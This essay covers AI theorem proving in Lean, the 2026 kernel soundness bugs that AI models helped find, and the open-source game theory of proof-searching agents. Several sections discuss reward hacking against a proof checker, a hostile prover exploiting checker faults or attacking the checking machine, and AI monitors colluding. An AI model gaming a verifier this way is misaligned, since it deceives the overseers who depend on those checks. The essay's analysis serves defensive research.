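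Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler systems on the nine solved problems. A basic loop of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean, without AlphaProof or the ranking, solved all nine, though it cost two to five times as much on two of the harder ones. AlphaProof's tree search, without Gemini, solved none.

AlphaProof's failure to solve any of the nine problems is weaker evidence against narrow systems than it looks. The nine were on the list because a system led by Gemini had already solved them, so problems that suit AlphaProof better had little chance of appearing on it. AlphaProof also ran without training on variants of the problems, the method that produced its Olympiad solutions.

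The third point matters most. The same basic loop with two smaller general models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also solved none of the nine. Both models have broad knowledge of the world, so that knowledge isn't enough to solve such problems. AlphaProof's failure may have as much to do with its small size, 3 billion parameters, as with what its training data left out.

Training on a wide range of text also led Gemini to make mistakes. In a sample of failed attempts, its proofs often relied on results that it called well known but that didn't exist. Lean doesn't accept a cited result without a proof, so none of these attempts counted as a success.

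Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. In optimization theory, it proved a better convergence rate for an algorithm that seeks a balance between two opposing objectives. The researchers had left the algorithm's step schedule blank in the Lean file, and Nexus found a schedule and the proof together. This is the result closest to the mathematics of learning systems. Most successes were in areas that Lean's library already covers well, such as combinatorics and number theory.

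### What general models have proved, and who checked

General models have also produced the most prominent results outside such tests, but the evidence behind these results varies.

At the 2025 Olympiad, an experimental general model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems in ordinary prose, earning a gold-medal score. Former medallists graded its answers for OpenAI, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which Aristotle then formalized in Lean. Lean could confirm that the proofs were correct but not that they were new. One of the problems, number 397, had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese Olympiad selection test.

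Counts of solved problems also need careful interpretation. DeepMind reported 13 successes after running its agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. Jiang and colleagues point out that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include answers that Aletheia found in existing literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) covers 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 remain open and 93 have partial solutions. Researchers seldom write papers about problems on which AI got nowhere, so these figures overstate how often AI succeeds. The oldest problem listed as fully resolved is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, proposed in 1913 and proved by Trygve Nagell in 1948.

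Some results are plainly new. Nature reports that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196 with a strategy that surprised specialists. He then wrote a paper on it with several mathematicians, including Terence Tao. OpenAI's ten results on long-standing problems came with Lean formalizations.

The largest claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Whether smooth motion under these equations can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, after which another model spent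 17 hours formalizing the result in Lean. Unlike AlphaProof, which uses Lean to check every step, this effort used Lean mainly at the end, to check an argument that general models had already found.

Early reports conflicted about what OpenAI had released. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, stressed that the company had announced its result on a press call, while the mathematicians it was in dispute with had published Lean proofs. But OpenAI's announcement from the same day links to a write-up and a Lean proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize for solving the problem, had not accepted the result at that point.

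Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found its 166 pages very hard to learn from. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been difficult to extract "any human understanding" from it. If alignment researchers need to understand a proof to build on it, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suspected they would, a correct proof that nobody can follow is much less useful to them.

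Someone also has to confirm that the statement in the Lean file is the prize problem, because small differences matter. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, whose result turned out to concern a related but different problem, the Euler equations with an added outside force.

### Why ARIA stopped funding specialized AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to pay for specialized systems. Its Safeguarded AI programme, under David "davidad" Dalrymple, aims to give mathematical assurance about what AI systems do. One part was developing a toolkit for writing and checking such assurances, and another was meant to fund a team to build AI systems that could use the toolkit.

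ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the agency had stopped choosing a team for the second phase of that work, shortly before applications closed, and would expand the toolkit instead. Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed, so a dedicated team would add much less. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not select any of the applicants.

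The new plan depends on general models getting better at formal proof. ARIA wants to release the toolkit openly so that AI companies can train their models on it, which is the opposite of keeping provers separate from general AI. Dalrymple argues that a trusted kernel will be much harder for models to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

### Does ignorance cost too much, or has nobody paid for it?

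One reading of this history is that narrow systems lose too much capability to be worth building. AlphaProof was the leading prover of 2024, and less than two years later a simple loop of Gemini and Lean solved nine open problems on which AlphaProof's search failed completely. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe a general shift from specially trained provers to simple loops around general-purpose models. Their report deserves some weight because it comes from the company that built AlphaProof, the best-known specialized prover.

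The other reading is that nobody has seriously tried to build a strong prover without knowledge of the world. Companies have put money into provers. AlphaProof's translation and main training took about 180,000 TPU-days, or nearly 500 years on a single chip, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) lists four start-ups that focus on mathematics: Harmonic, Logical Intelligence, Axiom Math and Math Inc. But in the same article, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University explains that companies are interested partly because they see mathematical precision as a key to general intelligence. A company with that aim has no reason to keep knowledge of the world out of its prover.

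ARIA's decision doesn't settle the matter either. Dalrymple argued that general models would do the same work anyway, not that specialized provers had failed or that ignorance would hold them back. His argument is a good reason to stop funding a specialized prover if the kernel's check is the only protection wanted. It carries less weight for people who also want the prover to know nothing about people or computers, since no general model can offer that. But they would have to fund the whole prover themselves and would probably get a weaker one.

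The second reading seems more accurate. Current narrow provers are weaker than the best general models, but they also tend to be smaller, and several were trained mainly on competition problems. None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of a prover's knowledge of the world.

A fair test would train two models of the same size with the same amount of computation, one on ordinary text and the other only on mathematical text with everything about people, places and machines filtered out. Both would then go through the same training with Lean and attempt the same open problems. A third model, trained only on formal statements, would help separate the value of world knowledge from the value of mathematical prose.

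The filtered model may do worse even if facts about the world are useless for proofs. AlphaProof trained on its code and mathematical text about 50 times over, which suggests that suitable text was scarce, and a stricter filter would leave even less. The worse performance might then come mainly from a shortage of text, and synthetic theorems like those used to train AlphaGeometry might make up for part of the shortage.

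## How far a machine-checked proof can be trusted

The case for using an untrusted prover depends on the checker, whether or not the prover knows anything about the world. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (June 2026), which describes a verification project in Lean, repeats the usual assurance that Lean's kernel will reject any invalid proof. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the developers released fixes between 22 July and 21 August for nine soundness bugs, which are faults that could lead Lean to accept a false statement. AI models had helped to find at least three of them.

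A single fault of this kind can make every statement provable, as a short piece of Lean shows:

```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

`False` is a statement with no proof in a sound system. If `h` is a proof of `False`, then `h.elim` is a proof of any statement `P`, because everything follows from a contradiction. Anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can then "prove" the Riemann hypothesis, its negation, or the safety of any program.

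### What has to be right

The first requirement is a consistent logic, and this is probably the smallest worry. Lean's logic is only slightly stronger than standard set theory. *Lean4Lean* (2024) cites a proof by Mario Carneiro that Lean is consistent as long as set theory stays consistent when one adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the version current at the time. But Lean 4 added features that Carneiro's proof doesn't directly cover, including nested inductive types. An inductive type defines a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. It is nested if it also appears inside another type, as in this tree, whose branches form a list of trees:

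```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

For every such definition, the kernel has to generate a matching rule for proofs by induction. The code that does this is complicated and contained several of the faults of 2026.

Trust in a proof also depends on its axioms, because a Lean file can declare any statement as an axiom, including the theorem it is supposed to prove. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a proof uses. The Lean Language Reference treats three axioms as standard: equivalent statements are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and one can treat related objects as equal by forming a quotient. A gap marked `sorry` appears in the list as an extra axiom. So does native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking each step, so the compiler also has to be right.

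The kernel in turn depends on Lean's runtime to manage memory, on a library called GMP to calculate with very large numbers, and on the operating system and processor. The August fixes included one for memory corruption in the runtime and one to replace an old version of GMP that could give wrong results in rare cases.

Lastly, the prover must not be able to interfere with the check. A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean processes the file. This code can write to the disk or change the notation so that a familiar-looking line means something else. The Lean Language Reference therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to deceive. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

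### The path of a submitted proof

For malicious proofs, Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator. Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes the procedure:

1. The user writes a challenge file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
2. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what code in the file can do to the rest of the computer.
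3. A separate tool exports the definitions, statements and proofs as plain data, with nothing in them to run.
4. Comparator checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files. If the solution has quietly redefined "prime number", the proof fails here.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms on the user's list.
6. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

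The result still depends on the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware and the files that the challenge imports. The user also must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because compiling it could have tampered with the challenge. Lean's kernel must be correct, unless nanoda is switched on too, in which case only one of the two must be. The statement also has to mean what the user thinks it means, which no kernel can confirm.

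Comparator also accepts challenges that leave a definition blank for the prover to fill in, but a person or another program must then check that definition. For example, a prover asked for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis can return the Riemann hypothesis itself, with a proof that is valid but uninformative.

In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (December 2025), Rute called the tool "at best, a beta version" and urged people to try it so that it would improve.

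### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved it.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, but it relied on a fault in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. In a postmortem, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the fault as a mistake in the program and not in Lean's logic. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the main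 passages.

The disproof also passed a version of nanoda that was about a week old. That version didn't have the first fault but had an unrelated one, which someone else had reported and the developers had fixed the week before. The disproof used both faults. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both faults came to light at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

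According to Lean's release notes, Comparator would not have helped without an up-to-date second kernel. De Moura still thinks the case supports using independent kernels, since the disproof needed two separate faults to pass.

### The other faults of that summer

The problem had looked less serious three days before Kumar published his disproof. Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had found a fault in the kernel. Lean's release notes for 22 July play it down because only a program running in the same process as the kernel could use it. Comparator keeps such programs out.

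By 10 August, Lean's release notes listed five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Comparator alone would have stopped three of them, but stopping the other two would also have required a second kernel. Four more fixes followed on 21 August.

| Fault | Fix released | Part played by AI | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulin's kernel fault | 22 July | GPT-5.6 Sol helped find it | Comparator |
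| Collatz fault | 28 July | Helped produce the false disproof | Current version of nanoda |
| Kernel's memory of earlier comparisons | 21 August | OpenAI's internal models found it | nanoda |
| Kernel's test for what counts as a statement | 21 August | OpenAI's internal models wrote a false proof | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| Memory corruption in the runtime | 21 August | Not reported | nanoda |
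| Old versions of GMP | 21 August | Not reported | Kernels that don't use GMP |

Lean's notes for the 14 September release list three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI, though some of these may be the same as the August ones.

The security company Trail of Bits found a different sort of problem while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean's editor marking an absurdly short proof of the theorem as correct. A library function for handling text behaved differently in compiled code than in its logical definition, and the proof used native evaluation to turn that difference into a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` showed the extra assumption the proof relied on. The developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and fixed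 the rest within five days. But the fault was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, so it had gone unreported for a long time.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so Lean is not unusual. Nine fixes in a month may mainly show how hard people and models were suddenly looking. Each fix removes a fault, but Lean 3's clean record is then weak evidence that its kernel would have withstood the same search.

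### Why a second kernel helps less against an adversary

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any person could read. The next day, the organization that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's kernel has versions in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that members of the Lean community ran OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed.

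Checking a proof with two kernels is a good safeguard against accidental errors. If each kernel wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept only about one bad proof in a million.

An adversary searches for faults rather than submitting bad proofs at random. If finding a usable fault in one kernel takes a month, finding one in each of two takes about two months, not a thousand times as long, and the Collatz disproof shows that a single file can sometimes exploit faults in both. If the kernels share a fault, the second adds no protection against it. Nanoda's kernel also had one of the August bugs, and Lean4lean, another independent checker, had the Collatz fault because its developers had copied the relevant part from the official kernel.

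### Training against a checker

AI companies have a reason to train models on Lean, since its checker can be used to reward correct proofs without a human judge. But training rewards any proof the checker accepts, including an invalid one. If a model trying a hard theorem finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts and a way past the checker once in 1,000, about ten of every eleven rewarded attempts are cheating, and training makes cheating more common. Cheating also earns more reward in the long run, because a model can reuse a proof of `False` to solve every problem, while a valid proof solves only one.

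There is no public evidence that this has happened with Lean's kernel, though nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether its models found the faults because they were asked to or while optimizing for a reward. Terence Tao describes the general tendency in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, saying that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

In September 2026, Max and Thomas, who both work on formal verification, made a $256 bet about AI-generated Lean proofs. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes one that passes Comparator, draws attention on Lean's main forum because it claims a significant result, and is found to be flawed only after at least 48 hours of discussion involving two or more experienced Lean programmers. The flaw can be in Lean or in the statement being proved. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

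Both sides of the bet expect people to find more soundness bugs and some model to exploit one. They disagree about how long experts would take to notice.

Max has a background in computer security, where he learned not to assume anything is secure. He expects companies to train heavily on Lean and the models to cheat, as models trained with reinforcement learning have done elsewhere. Some faults could be well hidden, perhaps even in the physical behaviour of memory chips. He worries more that rewarding a model for getting past both Lean's kernel and the people watching it would also teach it to deceive people.

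Thomas writes and reviews programs that work on Lean's own internals. He argues that a false proof has to pass every kind of inspection, and that hacks tend to be brittle. When someone writes out the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean source and reads it back in, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Code that tampers with Lean also has to call certain unusual functions, which reviewers can search for. Comparator exports a proof as plain data, so experts can examine it without running any of the attacker's code. But Thomas worries about a small exploit buried in a huge proof, now that models can write 100 million lines, and he admits he has thought less about misleading statements.

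Thomas's argument is convincing for famous results. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture invites suspicion, and reviewers, including Anthropic's model Claude, easily recognized Kumar's as a cheat. But the argument only covers proofs that get expert attention, which most machine-written proofs won't. It is less reassuring about a dull lemma that everyone expects to be true, in a file that nobody plans to read.

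Developers can lower the risk during training by mixing in statements they know to be false, so that any accepted proof of one reveals a fault. They could also keep one kernel out of training and use it only for later tests. If they add every available kernel to the reward, the model learns to satisfy all of them, and no unused kernel is left for testing.

### Verified kernels and other repairs

The most direct fix is to prove the kernel correct. Lean4lean is a checker for Lean written in Lean, so its developers can prove theorems about it. In 2024 they had a working checker but only part of the proof. The Collatz fault involved nested inductive types, which are among the last major pieces the proof still lacks. Finishing the proof would have exposed the fault, because the step that depended on the missing check would have failed.

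Even a complete proof would leave two gaps. A consistent system like Lean can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so lean4lean can show that the program follows the rules of Lean's logic, but it would need stronger assumptions to show that those rules never lead to a contradiction. The process is also somewhat circular, because an existing kernel has to check the proof about the new one. An accidental bug in the existing kernel is unlikely to be one that lets a flawed version of this proof pass, but people would have more reason to check the proof with other tools if an untrusted AI system wrote it.

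Candle, which Kumar co-developed and his company uses, is further along. It is a version of HOL Light, an older proof assistant with a simpler logic, and only functions in its kernel can create an object that counts as a theorem. The lecture *HOL Light* mentions versions of HOL Light and of another prover, Milawa, that researchers have verified down to machine code. Verification at that level also rules out errors the compiler introduces, though not faults in the processor. But Candle can't read Lean proofs, so someone would have to translate them into its logic, along with the large part of Lean's library they rely on.

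Breitner's lean-inductive-models is an option that takes less work and addresses Lean's weakest spot. It translates complicated inductive definitions into simpler ones, so that a checker for a simpler logic could confirm the result. It already catches both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from one of the August faults. Lean's developers have also made the kernel check the induction rules it generates.

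### Whether checking makes an untrusted prover harmless

Yudkowsky's dialogue about the sealed prover assumed a sound verifier, and the summer of 2026 showed how much that assumption carries. A hostile prover that finds a fault can get any false theorem accepted. It may also be able to attack the computer that does the checking, since memory corruption is a common way to take over a program. (Alice's plan to destroy the verifier with thermite looks less extravagant in this light.)

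A proof-only system is easier to contain than a general model, because nobody has to accept a Lean program from it. The operator can require the finished proof as plain data and run several small checkers on it on an isolated machine, which removes the attacks that depend on running code during the build. Withholding Lean's public source code and bug reports from the prover may also help. The models that found faults in 2026 could have read both, whereas a prover that had never seen them would have to find a fault by trial and error, although training against the kernel gives it millions of trials.

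A small chance of error remains, and a capable adversary can work to increase it. How much this matters depends on what people do with the theorem. A false theorem in agent foundations could mislead researchers for a while, but they can store the proof and recheck it with every new kernel. If a gate automatically runs any program with an accepted proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose for hardware, the program will already have run by the time someone finds the error.

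## Formally stated problems about agents that reason about themselves and each other

Agent foundations already has problems that can be stated in Lean, and AI systems have begun to solve some of them. The oldest are about programs that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about each other.

### FairBot against FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

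The prediction can change if the players are programs and each receives the other's code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program, because the opponent would then defect. But CliqueBot also defects against a program that differs from it only by one extra comment in the code.

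*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA can express facts about programs and proofs because numbers can encode both. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

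The outcome when two FairBots play each other is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which one occurs. The notation □φ means "PA proves φ".

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ says that if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this formula only when it can already prove φ, although one might expect it to prove the formula for every φ.

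Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that □φ is false, meaning that PA has no proof of φ. It also proves that if PA has no proof of φ, then adding "φ is false" to PA produces no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to PA produces a contradiction, PA proves φ.

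Now take two FairBots that different people wrote. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other will |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | Combine the two halves of line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each |
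| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Line 3, then line 2 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem applied to line 4 |

Both programs search through PA's proofs, so both find the proof of cooperation that line 5 guarantees, and both cooperate. No similar argument shows that both defect, because a FairBot acts only on proofs of cooperation. The derivation doesn't assume that the two programs have the same code, so they can be written in different programming languages.

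Larger groups can cooperate in a similar way. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses a lemma by James Payor, which says that if PA proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then PA proves φ. To prove the lemma, note that φ trivially implies □φ → φ, so PA proves □φ → □(□φ → φ). Combined with the assumption, this gives □φ → φ. PA therefore also proves □(□φ → φ), and the assumption then gives φ. Let φ be "everyone in the group cooperates". If each member cooperates when it finds a proof of □φ → φ, then all of them will cooperate. By the article's estimate, this approach is about three times as efficient as earlier ones that used Löb's theorem, measured by the length and complexity of the proofs.

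### Why a short program can predict these agents

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot misses the higher payoff it would get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. For the second proof it uses PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against CooperateBot.

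FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on whether certain statements can be proved about how its opponent acts against it or against simpler modal agents. FairBot, for instance, cooperates with Z exactly when □(Z cooperates with FairBot), where □ means "it is provable that".

Definitions like this can be written in provability logic, which has □ and the ordinary logical connectives but no arithmetic. Because every mention of the opponent's action is inside a □, the two agents' definitions have exactly one joint solution, which can be found mechanically. The method uses levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every □ statement is true there, which corresponds to the possibility that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. The actions at each level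 depend only on the levels below, so they can be worked out from level 0 up. Each agent's action eventually stops changing, and that is the action the agent actually takes.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's move against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot's move against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot's move against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
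| PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

At level 0, FairBot "has a proof" that DefectBot cooperates, so it cooperates. From level 1 on, FairBot defects, because cooperating would require DefectBot to have cooperated at level 0, and DefectBot always defects.

The table also shows why PrudentBot needs the stronger theory. If it searched in plain PA for a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, the search would fail because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot from level 1, and FairBot would defect in return from level 2. PA+1 avoids this because its extra axiom rules out level 0, where PA is inconsistent.

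Predicting a single match therefore takes no skill at finding proofs, and Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a small program. A prover would be more useful for claims about all modal agents at once. They prove one such claim that explains why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts against DefectBot. Suppose an agent checks only how its opponent acts against the agent itself, and PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent, so the agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

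*Is there only one FairBot?* contains a conjecture that a prover could take as it stands. It suggests that any agent of this simple kind that cooperates with itself and that nobody can exploit is FairBot. If "is FairBot" means having a definition equivalent to □p, where p is "the opponent cooperates with me", there is a quick counterexample. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, cooperates with itself by the same argument as before, and nobody can exploit it as long as PA+1 proves only true statements. It cooperates with an opponent that cooperates exactly if PA is consistent, while the original FairBot defects because PA can't prove its own consistency. Someone then has to decide whether two programs that differ only in their axioms should count as the same FairBot.

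The main question that Barasz and colleagues leave open is how to define "the best modal agent" sensibly. This question cannot go to a prover, because the answer would be a definition. For any two modal agents that ever act differently, some third agent cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no agent does best against all opponents. Barasz and colleagues also ask what happens with more than two players, or in games where the players have to divide a prize.

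### Programs that must stop searching

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so suppose each FairBot checks only proofs of up to *k* symbols. Löb's theorem then no longer applies directly, because it requires PA to prove that the programs cooperate if there is a proof of any length that they do. Their code guarantees this only for proofs of up to *k* symbols. If no proof is that short, both programs defect. A FairBot also can't establish its own cooperation by writing out its search, since that would take far more than *k* symbols.

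Andrew Critch closed this gap in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Roughly, suppose that for all large *k*, a system proves that φ(*k*) is true if φ(*k*) has a proof within a length limit that grows with *k*. Under certain conditions on the limit, the system then proves φ(*k*) for all large *k*, with proofs short enough for a limited search to find. Two FairBots with a large enough limit therefore cooperate, and both always finish running. They are far from practical because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with *k*.

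*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles what two such programs, DupocBot and CupodBot, do when they meet, a question that Critch and others had listed as open in 2022. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is the limited FairBot. CupodBot is its mirror image and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

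When DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every *k*. The proof uses a symmetry. Duclaux and colleagues use a version of PA with two extra symbols for the actions, and an axiom says that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1 without saying which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the actions in both programs turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so the match is the same as before with the players' positions exchanged. Every action has also flipped, so the two bots must play opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The result depends on the chosen proof system, and the argument doesn't directly carry over to one that fixes cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

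Some matches remain undecided because they depend on a precise, unanswered question about the lengths of proofs. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. But DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove, in at most *k* symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols failed. If it can, then the proof system also has a proof of about *k* symbols that it contains no contradiction of length about *k*. Each such statement has a proof, since one could check the finitely many cases, but nobody knows whether there is one that short. Duclaux and colleagues leave these matches as conditional theorems, with one outcome if the short proof exists and another if it doesn't. One could give the underlying question to a prover today, but it is a hard problem in mathematical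 logic.

Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and theorem statements for the Lean proofs, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a smaller library of nine programs, with handwritten Lean proofs for all 45 pairings. An AI pipeline then re-proved 40 of the 45 without help.

Earlier work on logic partly explains the larger project's size and speed. Duclaux and colleagues built on *Foundation*, a Lean library that includes Gödel's two incompleteness theorems and material on provability logic. FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic* is a separate Lean package for provability logic, and HOL Light has a version with a decision procedure. Duclaux and colleagues also mention a Lean project by Berns that covers the original modal agents, which have no limit on their search.

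Once they knew the outcome of each match, Duclaux and colleagues could study which programs would do well in a population. They worry that AI systems assigned to check each other's work might collude, which mutual cooperation represents in their model. In experiments with eight programs, cooperation mostly increased as the programs learned more about each other, apart from narrow exceptions when they knew very little. The theorems establish the outcomes of individual matches, but not whether the model resembles real AI systems.

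### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem helps FairBots cooperate, but it creates a problem for an agent that wants to build a successor. Such a tiling agent needs some reason to trust that its goals will survive in its successor and in every later generation, which is the subject of LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem, now called the Löbian obstacle.

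Suppose an agent acts only if a theory T proves that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. Before it can do so, T has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. Take any action *b*, and let □ now mean "T proves":

1. T can prove, from the successor's code, that the successor does *b* only if □(*b* is safe).
2. To conclude that *b* is safe, T also needs □(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe.
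3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that *b* is safe.

The agent would have to check in advance every action its successor might take. There would then be little point in building a successor, which is supposed to handle situations the original agent can't foresee. The agent could instead give the successor a weaker theory that T can prove trustworthy. But the successor's own successor would need a weaker theory still, and after enough generations the theory would be too weak to be useful.

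All of this is already proved, so a prover has nothing to add about the obstacle itself. Researchers need a different standard of trust that an agent can meet and that is still useful.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) studies logics of belief that avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. The paper presents them as a complement to Critch's approach, which uses the theorem. It argues that provability logic suits an agent whose environment consists of mathematical facts, but is a poor model of a rational person dealing with the outside world. It leaves open whether agents built on the new logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That question is nearly ready for a prover, but someone must first define the agents as precisely as FairBot is defined.

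Another response is to drop the demand for proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents preserve their goals. The paper sketches basic positive results about goal preservation for agents that maximize expected utility, which is the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its latest information.

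Results like these depend on what the agent knows about its own future choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note, relaxes one of the assumptions that Demski and colleagues make. If the agent's knowledge of which future choice will be best is off by at most ε, the final guarantee is also off by at most ε, because every other step in the derivation is an exact equality. The note states that this does not yet show that agents preserve their goals. That would also require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all the self-modifications it might consider.

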